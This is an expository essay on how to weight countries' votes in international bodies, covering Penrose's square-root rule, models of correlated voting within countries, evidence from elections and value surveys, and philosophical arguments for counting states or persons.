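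These percentages describe the voting rules, not how ministers behave. The Council usually tries to reach unanimity, and in 2008, 128 of its 147 decisions were unanimous. The rules still affect negotiations, because a government has less reason to hold out if the others can outvote it. But a model of random voting cannot show the size of this effect.

### Square-root weights for the whole world

Under Penrose's proposal, members of the General Assembly would have the following weights, based on Worldometer's population figures for 2026. The weights of all 193 members add up to about 832,000.

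| Country | Population | Weight (square root) | Share of weight | Share of UN members' population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 million | 38,400 | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| China | 1,413 million | 37,600 | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| United States | 349 million | 18,700 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 97 | 0.012% | 0.0001% |

The Jagiellonian formula gives a threshold of about 55.5% for these weights, which is lower than in the EU because the Assembly has many more members.

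If all inhabitants vote, an Indian has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of deciding the national vote, and a Tuvaluan has about a 1 in 121 chance. A bell-curve approximation gives India a roughly 20% chance of deciding a random vote in the Assembly, and Tuvalu a chance of about 0.05%. Multiplying the two chances gives each person about a 1 in 235,000 chance of deciding the Assembly's vote.

India and China together have 35% of the population of UN members but would have only 9% of the weight under the square-root rule. Many Indians and Chinese might find it hard to accept this as equality. The rule equalizes only each person's chance of deciding an outcome, and only if people in each country divide as evenly as coin tosses do.

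Even so, the largest countries would do far better than under one state, one vote. India's share would rise almost ninefold, and Tuvalu would lose about 98% of its share. Only the 70 or so members with more than about 18.6 million people would gain voting weight, so this plan, like the others for reweighting the Assembly, would need the votes of dozens of states that would lose weight.

No major intergovernmental body uses the rule. Słomczyński and Życzkowski list a few international associations that have used voting procedures of this kind, including the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement.

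### Equality between persons, states as blocs

The square-root rule assigns weights to states for reasons that concern only persons. Penrose's argument gives Malta no weight for being a sovereign state, whereas the Cambridge Compromise gives every state base seats and the IMF gives every member basic votes. Malta gets more weight per person than Germany only to offset the German minister's ability to cast the votes of a much larger bloc.

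Penrose's argument applies only where each country votes as a bloc. If ministers could split their country's weight to match opinion at home, weights proportional to population would give the same result as counting people directly, and square-root weights would give people in small countries too much influence. For the same reason, Penrose's result does not justify using square roots to distribute seats in the European Parliament, where members from the same country can vote on different sides. An AI developer, or any other organisation that can collect people's answers directly, may not need national blocs.

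Dividing or merging blocs also changes the total weight of the people in them. If a country of 100 million split into four equal states, each would have half the old country's weight, so together they would have twice as much. This is appropriate if the four states then vote independently, because each is less likely to decide the outcome than the united country was. If they keep voting together, their people have gained influence simply by drawing borders. Strictly applied, the rule would treat such an alliance as a single bloc, but governments are unlikely to agree on which alliances are that close.

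The model also assumes that each minister follows the national majority on every proposal. In practice, voters choose a government every few years, on many issues at once, and that government votes on thousands of details that most people have never heard of. A minister may also vote against the majority at home. Equal influence over who governs is still valuable, but it is a weaker form of equality than the equal influence over each proposal that the formula is meant to provide.

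Even if ministers vote as most of their citizens wish, the rule does not guarantee that the majority of people across the union will get their way. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* describes a union of 100 million people: one state of 49 million, three of 16 million each and three of 1 million each. The largest state favours a proposal by 25 million to 24 million. The three smallest also favour it, while the three middle-sized states each oppose it by 12 million to 4 million. Only 39% of the union's people are in favour.

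This proposal passes under a double majority with thresholds of just over half, because the four states in favour have 52% of the population. It fails under square-root weights by 12 votes to 10, which is the outcome most people want.

But the example depends on the narrow vote in the largest state. Suppose instead that everyone in the largest state and in two of the smallest supports the proposal, and everyone else opposes it. The proposal has the support of 51% of the people but only 9 of the 22 square-root votes, so it fails, although it would have passed with weights proportional to population. Square-root weights work better than population weights when large countries are closely divided, but worse when people within each country agree.

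## How the best weights change when compatriots think alike

Penrose's square-root rule assumes that people vote independently of their compatriots, as if each tossed a coin. But compatriots follow the same news, live under the same government and react to the same events. The *within-country correlation*, r, measures how much these shared influences make their opinions move together. It is 0 if they vote independently and 1 if they always agree. A correlation far too small to notice in conversation can shift the best weights from the square root of population almost to population itself.

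### The size of a national majority

Since supporters and opponents at home partly cancel out, a country's best weight depends on how large the margin between them typically is.

Count each yes vote as +1 and each no vote as −1, and suppose that both are equally likely. The sum of a country's n votes is S, and the size of S is the margin. Squaring S produces n terms that multiply a vote by itself, each equal to 1. It also produces n(n − 1) terms that multiply the votes of two different people, each equal to r on average. So

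average of S² = n + n(n − 1)r

The square root of this average gives the typical size of the margin:

typical margin = √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

If the correlation r is 0, the typical margin in a population of n people is √n, as Penrose assumed. Once (n − 1)r is much larger than 1, the margin is close to n√r, which is proportional to population. The change happens at a population of around 1/r, which is only 100 people for a correlation of 0.01.

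The table compares a country of 10,000 people, about the size of Tuvalu, with one of 1.4 billion, about the size of China.

| | 10,000 people | 1.4 billion people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical margin if r = 0 | 100 | 37,400 | 374 |
| Typical margin if r = 0.01 | 1,005 | 140 million | 139,000 |
| Population | 10,000 | 1.4 billion | 140,000 |

With a correlation of 0.01, two compatriots agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Yet among 1.4 billion people, this raises the typical margin from 0.003% of the votes to about 10%, as in a 55–45 result.

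Differences between individuals largely cancel out when millions of people vote, but an influence that pushes everyone the same way does not. With n voters, individual differences add about √n votes to the margin, while a shared influence adds a fixed share of n.

The ratio of best weights for Germany and Malta rises quickly even at much lower correlations. The last column gives the exponent a for which weights of n^a would produce the same ratio.

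| Within-country correlation | Germany's best weight, relative to Malta's | Equivalent exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 million | 16.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 in a million | 91 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 151 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 152 | 1.00 |

These calculations assume that the correlation is the same in every country. If it is lower in larger countries, the result can be quite different.

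### Weights that maximise welfare

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, asked which weights give the people of a union the greatest total benefit when one representative from each country votes for change or for the status quo. If opinions in different countries are independent, each country's weight should equal the net benefit its people can expect when the result goes the way their representative voted. If everyone has the same amount at stake and 62% of a country's people support their representative's vote, the country's weight is 24% of its population (62% minus the 38% who disagree).

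One of their examples has three countries with one, one and three inhabitants. Each person gains 1 from getting their way and loses 1 otherwise. If all five vote independently, the three-person country splits 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 the rest, so its average margin is 1.5. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, just as under one state, one vote, and the average total benefit is 1.75. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the largest country decide alone and reduce the benefit to 1.5.

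Now suppose the three compatriots always agree. Their margin is always 3, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 3. The largest country decides alone, as it would if individual votes were counted, since it has three of the five people. The average benefit is 3, compared with 2.5 if each country had one vote.

Barberà and Jackson relate weights to population in larger countries by dividing each country into equal-sized blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks vote independently. If blocks are the same size in every country, larger countries have more of them, and the best weights are roughly proportional to the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

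In the first version of the model, the square-root rule can still hold when compatriots' views are correlated. In a country of n people divided into blocks of b, each person shares a block with b − 1 of the other n − 1 people. The average correlation between compatriots is therefore (b − 1)/(n − 1), and the typical margin is √(nb). With blocks of a million people, Germany has 83 blocks and a correlation of about 0.012, which is higher than in the example with Tuvalu and China. The square-root rule still holds because correlation falls roughly in proportion as population rises, from 0.1 in a country with ten blocks to 0.012 in Germany. The rule fails when correlation stays the same as countries grow, or falls more slowly than their populations rise.

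Barberà and Jackson found that blocks of a million people account for 96% of the variation between countries' Council weights in the Treaty of Nice, compared with 81% for weights proportional to population. This fit describes what governments negotiated and does not measure how opinions cluster. Barberà and Jackson consider it clear that countries such as Malta and Luxembourg have more than one block, but fewer than the largest countries do. This suggests weights between those of the two versions of the model.

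The best threshold is a separate question, and it depends on how much people lose from a change they oppose compared with what they gain from one they support. If they lose g times as much, the threshold should be g/(g + 1). The 73.9% threshold in the Treaty of Nice would be right if unwanted changes hurt about three times as much as wanted ones help, and a 65% threshold would be right if they hurt 1.86 times as much.

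A country's weight also depends on how well its representative reflects opinion at home. Under this formula, a dictator whose votes are unrelated to what the people want would get no weight, however large the country. Applying this in the UN General Assembly would require someone to judge how representative each government is, and governments would be unlikely to accept that.

### When winning more often matters less

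The weights that produce the greatest total benefit do not necessarily benefit everyone equally. If every country has the same number of blocks, people in larger countries do at least as well under these weights as people in smaller ones, and usually better.

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier, Macé and Treibich, 2013) changed the way benefits add up by assuming that people value getting their way more often, but value each further increase less than the last. A gain for people who usually lose is then worth more than an equal gain for people who usually win, which favours degressive weights.

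Suppose three countries have 3, 3 and 7 people, compatriots always agree, and countries vote independently. With weights proportional to population, the largest country always gets its way and each of the other two gets its way half the time, so on average 10 of the 13 people get their way. With equal votes, each country gets its way three-quarters of the time, which satisfies 9.75 people on average. Population weights are therefore slightly better if each instance of a person getting their way counts the same. But if a person's welfare is the square root of how often they get their way, equal votes are slightly better, with total welfare of 11.26 compared with 11.24 under population weights.

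*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016), which reviews research on two-tier votes, also describes conditions under which the best weights rise less than proportionally with population. The right exponent depends on how quickly the value of winning falls, which is hard to measure, so the argument from diminishing returns does not establish a particular one. The argument matters most when one bloc is large enough to win much more often than the others, as India or China might under population weights.

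### Weights that match a popular vote

Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, instead look for the weights that bring the delegates' weighted vote as close as possible to the margin in a vote of the whole population. They call the gap between the two the *democracy deficit* and minimise its average square. If countries vote independently, each country's best weight is its average margin, whatever causes people within it to agree or disagree.

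They then compared two ways compatriots might come to think alike. In the *collective bias model*, a shared influence, such as a national tradition or a group of opinion makers, pushes everyone towards yes or no on each proposal. If the influence is z, between −1 and 1, each person votes yes with probability (1 + z)/2. A value of 0.5 gives everyone a 75% chance of voting yes, so the margin is about half the population. With many voters, the average margin is the population times the average size of z. The best weights are therefore proportional to population unless z is always 0.

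The other model comes from the physics of magnets. In the *Curie–Weiss model*, people influence one another, and each tends to side with the rest of the country. The parameter β measures the strength of this influence:

| Strength of mutual influence | Best weights are proportional to |
|---|---|
| β below 1 | n^(1/2) |
| β equal to 1 | n^(3/4) |
| β above 1 | n |

When the strength of mutual influence, β, is below its critical value of 1, it multiplies the typical margin by 1/√(1 − β). A β of 0.75 doubles the margin in large and small countries alike, so the ratio between their weights stays the same. When β is above 1, agreement spreads through the whole country and the majority is a fixed share of its population.

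Square-root weights can therefore still be best if conversations between neighbours have only local effects, but not if a national broadcaster or government influences everyone, even weakly. People in most countries experience both kinds of influence, so the collective bias model seems closer to reality.

*Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) allows β to differ between countries, develops ways to reconstruct it and derives the resulting weights. If two countries had the same population but β was 0 in one and 0.75 in the other, the second would get twice the weight. These weights may bring the council closer to a popular vote, but they reward conformity, so a government could increase its country's weight by discouraging dissent. Using the same exponent for every country avoids this incentive.

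Even the best weights leave a large democracy deficit when compatriots share an influence, because a delegate casts the same weight after a 51–49 vote at home as after a 90–10 vote. The resulting error does not become small relative to population as countries grow.

### Opinions that cross borders

These results depend on countries voting independently of one another, but a war, a pandemic or a popular film can move opinion in many countries at once. Kirsch and Langner show that if one strong influence pushes everyone in the union the same way, almost any weights work equally well, because every large country then has a majority on the same side.

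Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, studied voters who influence each other within and across borders. When these influences are weak, the best weight for each country is a constant plus an amount proportional to the square root of its population. The constant is the same for every country, like basic votes at the IMF or base seats in the European Parliament, but here it comes from the way opinions spread, not from the equality of states.

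When the influences are strong and all countries pull in the same direction, any weights are optimal. If countries form two opposing camps, only the difference between the camps' total weights matters, and each camp can divide its total among its members in any way. Sometimes the formula gives negative weights, so a council with ordinary votes cannot reach the smallest possible deficit.

For a world organisation, this means weights matter most on questions that divide countries from one another. If national opinions tend to move together, a poor choice of weights does less harm.

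### Choices along a scale

Governments often negotiate over an amount, such as how high a tariff should be or how much pollution to allow, rather than choosing between yes and no. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017) looked for weights that give everyone equal influence over such choices.

In the model, each person has a preferred point on the scale. Each country's delegate takes the country's median position, which has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The council then chooses the weighted median of the delegates' positions. A person determines the outcome if they are the median voter at home and their delegate is the weighted median in the council.

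In a country of n people, each person has a 1/n chance of being the median. A delegate's chance of determining the council's choice is proportional to the country's weight and to the likelihood that its position falls near the centre of the scale. If all preferences are independent, the median of a country with four times as many people has half the spread, so its delegate is twice as likely to be near the centre. Weights proportional to √n then give delegates influence proportional to n, which exactly offsets each person's 1/n chance of being the median at home.

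The result changes if each country also has a shared influence that moves all its people along the scale. With bell curves, the variance of the national median (the square of its spread) is

variance of the national median = πG/(2n) + H

where G is the variance among individuals within a country and H is the variance of the shared influence between countries. The first term almost disappears in a large country, while the second stays the same. Delegates from large and small countries are then about equally likely to be near the centre, so their weights have to be proportional to population.

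Very little variation between countries is enough to make the best weights nearly proportional to population. Suppose two countries have one million and four million people, and H is 0.002% of G. The larger country's delegate is then only about 3% more likely to be near the centre than the smaller country's, instead of twice as likely. The best ratio of weights is about 3.9, compared with a population ratio of 4 and a square-root ratio of 2.

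In the 2012 version of this work, Kurz and colleagues simulated a Council with the populations of 27 EU members. They raised H only to about 0.001% of G, but within that range the best rule changed from the square root to influence proportional to population. The abstract of the published version calls the square-root result "fragile".

Unlike the square-root result, the result for similar compatriots also holds at thresholds above 50%. But it concerns influence rather than weight, so Kurz and colleagues recommend choosing weights that make each country's *Shapley value* proportional to its population. The Shapley value measures how often a country's delegate brings a coalition up to the threshold when delegates join one at a time, across every possible order.

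They suggest that a union could use square-root weights for issues like competition policy, where opinions may vary in much the same way in every country, and population weights for issues like fishing, where opinions depend on whether a country has a coast. This fits the theory, but it would give governments a new reason to argue about which category each proposal belongs to.

### A test on real elections

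The best weights depend on whether correlation falls as countries grow. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) therefore examines the margins of actual elections. If people voted independently, an electorate 100 times as large would have percentage margins a tenth as large. If percentage margins do not depend on the number of voters, n, a voter's chance of deciding the result falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and weights proportional to population are fair.

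They fitted the curve

percentage margin = c × n^k

to each set of elections. Independent voting predicts that k is −0.5, while margins that do not depend on size would make it 0. For votes by state in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, k was −0.16. They repeated the test on both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. In every case, k was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and they summarise the overall pattern as about −0.1.

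California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election. If people voted independently, California's typical percentage margin would be about 84% smaller than Vermont's. If the typical margin were instead proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.16, California's would be about 44% smaller.

A simulation by Gelman and colleagues helps explain the difference. They took presidential results from congressional districts, removed the national swing in each election, and combined districts at random into imaginary states, which removed everything that real districts share because they belong to the same state or region. The exponent in these imaginary states was −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's theory predicts. The square-root rule therefore works when its assumptions hold, but people in real states have more in common than those assumptions allow.

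Gelman and colleagues also used estimates from a forecasting model with separate national, regional and state errors. This addresses the objection that a nationwide swing enlarges margins in every US state without showing how to weight states against one another. In presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, excluding 1968, a voter's chance of deciding the national result varied little with the size of the state. Voters in the very smallest states had a slightly higher chance because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

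An exponent of −0.1 for percentage margins implies weights proportional to n^0.9. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, describe models in which the spread of vote shares falls more slowly with population than under random voting. This can happen when people agree most with their neighbours, less with others in their region, and least with the rest of the country. A larger country then has more variety, but less than it would if its people voted independently.

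If the same pattern held worldwide, India's weight would be about 48,000 times Tuvalu's. A Tuvaluan would then have 3.3 times the weight of an Indian, compared with 397 times under the square-root rule. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend the 0.9 power because weights proportional to population are close to it and easier to explain.

The evidence is strong for elections in the United States but less direct for votes between governments. Parties choose candidates and policies to win, so election results may be closer than the split in public opinion on a proposal about fishing or data protection. The European data also cover far fewer countries than the UN has members. Even so, anyone who wants to use square-root weights would need a reason to expect opinion on international proposals to behave much more like coin tosses than votes for parties do.

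### Whether a constitution should ignore actual opinion

Defenders of the square-root rule reply that it was never meant to predict elections. A constitution may last for generations, so its designers should not adapt it to current alliances or opinions. The economist Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues for counting every possible combination of votes because "each voter has the right to choose how to vote". On this view, the rule assumes random voting because voters are free to vote as they choose.

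Gelman and colleagues argue that a voting rule meant to work in general should fit the general pattern of voting. They accept that a constitution should not respond to temporary political patterns, and nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes because it reliably supports one party. But they point out that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. The collective bias model, for instance, treats every voter the same and favours neither yes nor no, but allows compatriots to vote alike.

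This answer is convincing if the purpose is to equalise the influence that people can actually expect. A designer can know that compatriots tend to agree without knowing what they agree on. Assuming that r is exactly 0 is no more neutral than assuming that it is 0.01, and it greatly affects the weights.

Grimmett distinguishes two meanings of influence. *Absolute influence* is the chance that one person's vote changes the result. *Conditional influence* is how much more likely a proposal is to pass when that person votes yes than when they vote no. The two measures are equal if people vote independently, but can differ enormously otherwise.

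Suppose everyone in a country has a one-third chance of voting yes on half of all proposals and a two-thirds chance on the other half. In a large country, a tie almost never happens, so absolute influence shrinks exponentially as population grows. Equalising absolute influence across countries would require weights that grow exponentially with population, which nobody would consider fair. But conditional influence stays close to one-third in any large country, because a person's vote is evidence of how their compatriots are voting.

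Grimmett's link between influence and the average margin holds even for correlated votes if influence means conditional influence. In the example, weights based on the average margin would be proportional to population. But someone can have high conditional influence just by agreeing with the majority on most proposals, even if their vote never changes the result. Grimmett leaves open which definition is right for votes in general. Absolute influence seems the better measure if freedom to change the result is what matters, but real voting patterns then make equality very hard to achieve.

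*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* also replies to Gelman and colleagues, using an experiment in which participants controlled blocks of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard power indices reflected the blocks' political power, but the blocks' vote shares did not. This supports using an index to judge how much influence a delegate's weight provides. It does not show that people within a country vote independently, because the experiment concerned bargaining between blocks. The experiment's result and Gelman and colleagues' finding can both be true, so a union could base each country's target influence on population and use an index to find weights that achieve it.

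### How much values vary within and between countries

Election margins provide one estimate of how alike compatriots are. Surveys of values provide another, by dividing the variation in people's answers into differences within countries and differences between national averages. In the model that Kurz and colleagues use, the between-country share of the variance equals the within-country correlation:

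r = H / (H + G)

If national averages account for 10% of the variance, r is 0.1.

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural framework, which covers values such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. About 80% of the variation in these values was within countries, and about 20% was between them. They concluded that a person's country is often a poor guide to their values and that occupation or wealth may be a better one.

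The Global Preferences Survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, trust, altruism and reciprocity among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker, Dohmen and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for roughly a tenth of the total variation, and differences within countries for the rest.

Such results show that nationality matters little for individuals, but it still matters for majorities, where Penrose's assumption is not close enough. Suppose that differences within countries account for 90% of the variance between people, and differences between countries account for 10%. In a country of a million people, individual differences contribute 0.9 divided by a million to the variance of the national average, while the country's shared influence still contributes 0.1. The shared influence therefore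 accounts for more than 99.99% of the variation in the national average.

Turning opinions into yes or no votes weakens the correlation, but not enough to make square-root weights the best choice. If opinions follow a bell curve and people vote yes when they are above its midpoint, the correlation between votes is (2/π) × arcsin(r). A between-country share of 20% gives a correlation of 0.13, and a share of 10% gives 0.06. Both are well above the 0.01 in the first example. For countries of 10,000 and 1.4 billion people, the ratio of best weights would be about 139,900 in either case, almost the same as the population ratio.

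Survey figures are only a rough guide to r. Careless answers add to variation within countries, while differences in translation or in how readily people choose extreme answers can add to variation between them. Surveys also measure lasting values such as trust, not opinions on the proposals governments vote on. Two countries might differ in how much their people value tradition but have similar opinions on a shipping regulation.

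These errors would have to be enormous to make square-root weights best. Even if the true between-country share were a thousandth of the estimate from the Global Preferences Survey, r would be about 0.0001, and Germany's best weight would still be 151 times Malta's. A more serious problem for population weights is that correlation may fall as population rises, as it does when blocks are the same size everywhere. An average share for all countries cannot show whether this happens. The election results are better evidence, and they suggest that correlation falls only slightly.

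The high share of variation in opinion within countries is a better argument against bloc voting than for the square-root rule, because under any weights a delegate who casts a country's whole vote ignores everyone who disagreed with the national majority.

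## Arguments for counting states and for counting persons

The models of two-tier voting produce different best weights, but all are based on the assumption that weights should serve individual people. Barberà and Jackson, for example, add up what each person gains or loses from a decision, so a country's gain is only the total for its inhabitants. Someone who thinks nations have claims of their own would reject this assumption, and no survey or election result can settle the disagreement.

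### The case for persons

In moral philosophy, *cosmopolitanism* is the view that moral concern is ultimately for individual people, wherever they live. *On Cosmopolitanism* (2010) quotes a 1992 definition by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who calls persons the "ultimate units of concern". On this view, everyone has this status equally, and nations and states matter only indirectly, through their members.

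The argument for counting persons is that only individuals can suffer, enjoy their lives or see their plans fail. When a government says that a treaty would harm the nation, one can always ask which people would be worse off. A country's interest in its fishing waters consists of the interests of people who catch the fish, eat them or want their coastal villages to survive. Suppose a decision would harm everyone in two countries equally, and one country has a thousand times as many people. Giving the countries equal weight then treats each person in the larger one as mattering a thousandth as much as each person in the smaller one.

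Another argument is that nationality is a matter of luck. Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, compares a Mexican with a US citizen who has far better prospects merely because she was born on the other side of a line. He considers this as morally arbitrary as a difference in sex, skin colour or parents' wealth. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005) quotes Simon Caney, who likewise holds that nationality should not determine what a person is entitled to.

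These arguments were mostly about wealth. Pogge wanted governments to pay a tax on the oil and minerals they extract, with the proceeds going to the world's poorest people. But he also objected that members of different peoples have unequal chances to influence the international decisions that affect them. He did not defend this point at length, but it applies to voting weights. If birthplace should not determine someone's income, it is hard to see why it should give a Tuvaluan 157,700 times the weight of an Indian in the General Assembly.

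Equal concern for people does not by itself require giving them equal votes. A judge can give equal concern to everyone in a dispute without letting any of them vote on the verdict.

### Rawls and the equality of peoples

Pogge was responding to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice relies on a thought experiment called the *original position*. In it, representatives choose the basic rules of a society without knowing whom they represent, so they cannot favour their own side. Pogge explains that within one society, every citizen has a representative.

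Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, an essay he later expanded into a book, extended the experiment to international relations. Each people has one representative, whether it has a billion members or a hundred thousand. Representatives of liberal democracies agree on a set of principles, and representatives of non-liberal peoples that Rawls considers decent then do the same. One of the principles is that "Peoples are equal and parties to their own agreements".

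In the original position, a representative who might speak for any of the 193 UN members has a 19% chance of speaking for one of the 37 with fewer than a million inhabitants, and so has good reason to protect small states. If the representative might instead speak for any person in the world, the chance of speaking for an inhabitant of those 37 states falls to about 0.15%, while the chance of speaking for someone in the seven largest is 51%. The original position therefore cannot show whether to count peoples or persons, because whoever sets up the experiment has already chosen between them.

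Rawls gave modest reasons for starting with peoples. According to *Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011), he thought a theory had to start somewhere and saw no compelling reason to prefer persons at this stage. He also noted that peoples with governments already exist all over the world, so a theory about them has something to apply to.

Self-determination gives a stronger reason. The people of a country have built its laws, schools and welfare system together and have to live with the results, so even a large majority of outsiders has no obvious right to redesign those institutions. This argument supports a people's right to run its own affairs and to refuse agreements it dislikes. But like Vattel's argument for the equality of nations, it does not show that peoples should have equal votes in a body that can overrule some of them.

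Rawls and Pogge also disagree about whether it matters that most borders are the result of violence and coercion. Rawls argues that the borders between US states are historically arbitrary too, and that this is no argument against having them if the states serve good political purposes. Pogge answers that it makes little difference whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but a great deal whether they are born in Mexico or the United States. His answer works for income but less well for votes. Every US state has two senators regardless of population, so birthplace affects how much a person's vote for the Senate counts, and Americans have long argued about whether this is fair.

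Other critics focus on how interdependent countries have become. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, finds Rawls's method plausible for rules between states, but argues that the representatives would choose quite different principles if they considered that global institutions, as well as national ones, shape people's lives. Beitz argued in the 1970s for applying Rawls's domestic principles of distribution worldwide. But in *Rawls's Law of peoples* (2000), he calls Rawls's theory a powerful challenge, because a view with more conservative premises might lead to many of the same policies.

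### Consent as the price of cooperation

Another argument for counting states is practical: a world organisation needs them to join. A small country that expects larger ones to outvote it every time has little reason to accept binding decisions. It may join only if every state has an equal vote, and everyone may be better off with a working organisation that gives people unequal weight than with none.

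This argument favors the countries that can most easily stay away, usually large or rich ones. It justifies the permanent members' vetoes in the Security Council at least as well as Tuvalu's vote in the General Assembly, and it resembles the argument for giving votes to financial contributors. It explains why negotiators accept certain weights but does not show that those weights are fair.

### Christiano: equal persons, consenting states

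In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) accepts the cosmopolitan premise but still gives states the central role. He starts from the right of persons to an equal say in the institutions they live under. He argues that only states can currently hold large-scale power directly accountable to ordinary people. International organisations are accountable to people mainly through governments, so persons can best protect their interests if their state has to consent before an agreement binds it.

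He rejects one state, one vote because states differ so much in size that equal votes treat people unequally. But he also rejects a majority vote of persons across borders. Suppose China and Vietnam put a treaty to a combined vote of all their citizens. China has roughly fourteen times as many people, so about 54% of Chinese people could pass the treaty even if everyone in Vietnam objected. He argues that giving the two countries equal total votes would not solve the problem, because it would count persons unequally and expose China's institutions to the same kind of interference.

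Christiano's main concern is what he calls the *political integrity* of societies. A society's courts, schools and tax systems have developed together over a long time, and a law imposed from outside may not fit them. If each state negotiates and then consents, it can work out how to combine its new obligations with its existing ones. Christiano defends this division of labour because it serves people everywhere until better global institutions exist, not because nations have value of their own.

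He adds several conditions:

- The states that consent must be highly representative of their people.
- Experts may help to make rules, but only in pursuit of aims that the states have set.
- Negotiations must be fair, which rules out fraud and force but also pressure from great differences in economic or military power.
- A state may refuse to cooperate on urgent aims such as avoiding environmental catastrophe only if it can give a reasonable explanation. Leaving others to do the work, or rejecting nearly all scientific opinion, does not count as one.

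If a state refuses without such an explanation, others may put pressure on it, so consent is much less absolute than in ordinary treaty law. For this reason, in *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, Martí describes the view as mainly statist but very qualified.

In Christiano's theory, states are the parties that consent, but his view of how much bargaining power each should have is closer to counting persons. He thinks power should depend on how much a society has at stake. Since a larger population generally has more at stake, bargaining power should be proportional to population, other things being equal. It should not rise with wealth, because a small gain from trade may pay for primary schools in a poor country and hardly matter in a rich one.

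Christiano admits that his theory is incomplete because he does not provide voting rules that would give states this power. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, describes the model as aggregating consent twice, first from individuals and then from states. He objects that Christiano does not fully recognise how much international legitimacy should constrain national democracies. Other critics want a global democracy in which all adults take part as equals. Christiano replies that he sees nothing incoherent in pursuing equality between persons through voluntary agreements between states.

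*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) also opposes global democracy, but because countries do not yet depend on one another enough. It argues that people need a common legal order, one that substantially limits their states, only if they could not treat each other justly without it. If so, the case for counting persons would grow stronger as decisions in one country affect others more. It could already be strong for some subjects, such as the climate, and weak for others, such as school curricula.

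### Demoicracy: counting both at once

Proponents of *demoicracy* reject the choice between states and persons. The word comes from *demoi*, the plural of the Greek *demos*, a people. In *European Demoicracy and Its Crisis*, Nicolaïdis (2013) defines demoicracy as a union of peoples, understood both as states and as citizens, "who govern together but not as ...".

Nicolaïdis developed the idea of demoicracy in debates about the EU. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2013), she argues that separate peoples can open their institutions to one another and recognise each other's laws and traditions without merging. She disagrees both with those who say Europe cannot be democratic because Europeans are not a single people and with those who want to make them into one, because both wrongly assume that a democracy needs a single people. She does not offer a full theory or a formula for weights.

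In *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011) change Rawls's thought experiment so that representatives of individual citizens and representatives of *statespeoples* (peoples organised as states) choose principles together. Citizens would not accept a union in which only governments make the laws, and statespeoples would not accept one that counts only individuals, so the two groups agree on equal legislative rights for both.

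Cheneval and Schimmelfennig accept that equality between citizens and equality between statespeoples cannot both be complete if countries differ in size. They suggest either two linked legislative bodies or a popular vote that counts the same ballots twice, once for all citizens together and once by country. Switzerland similarly requires constitutional amendments to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig conclude that a proposal should fail if the two legislative bodies cannot find a compromise.

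They judge that the EU meets this standard fairly well, with a Parliament for citizens and a Council for states. But neither body counts purely by persons or purely by states. Malta has about ten times as many seats per person in the Parliament as Germany, and the Council counts population as well as states. If the Parliament weighted all persons equally and the Council weighted all statespeoples equally, Germany would have many more seats in the Parliament and its population would no longer matter in the Council.

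The main evidence for demoicracy is that national loyalties are strong. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig cite research from 2008 in which fewer than 15% of people in the EU identified only or mainly as Europeans, while about 40% had an exclusively national identity. A cosmopolitan could accept these figures and treat the wish for national representation as one more interest that persons have. The figures therefore do not show that a nation deserves weight beyond what its members' interests justify.

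The thought experiment doesn't show this either, because Cheneval and Schimmelfennig say openly that they presuppose the equality of statespeoples as a condition of fairness. Their theory works out what follows if both units matter, but it gives a committed cosmopolitan little reason to accept that they do. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni has suggested that proposals for demoicracy turn out to be either an association of governments or a federal union. That seems too strong for a system that requires two majorities, but someone still has to decide what happens when the majorities conflict. If nothing passes, the existing rules stay in place, which favors those who benefit from them.

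The idea is also difficult to apply to the whole world because *Demoi-cracy in the European Union* (Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig, 2015) limits its proper domain to democratic states.

### Governments that do not speak for their people

Every argument that a state's vote serves its people depends on some connection between what the government does and what the people want. That connection is weakest where the government is unelected. Rulers there can protect themselves with a vote that belongs to the whole people, and the people cannot remove them.

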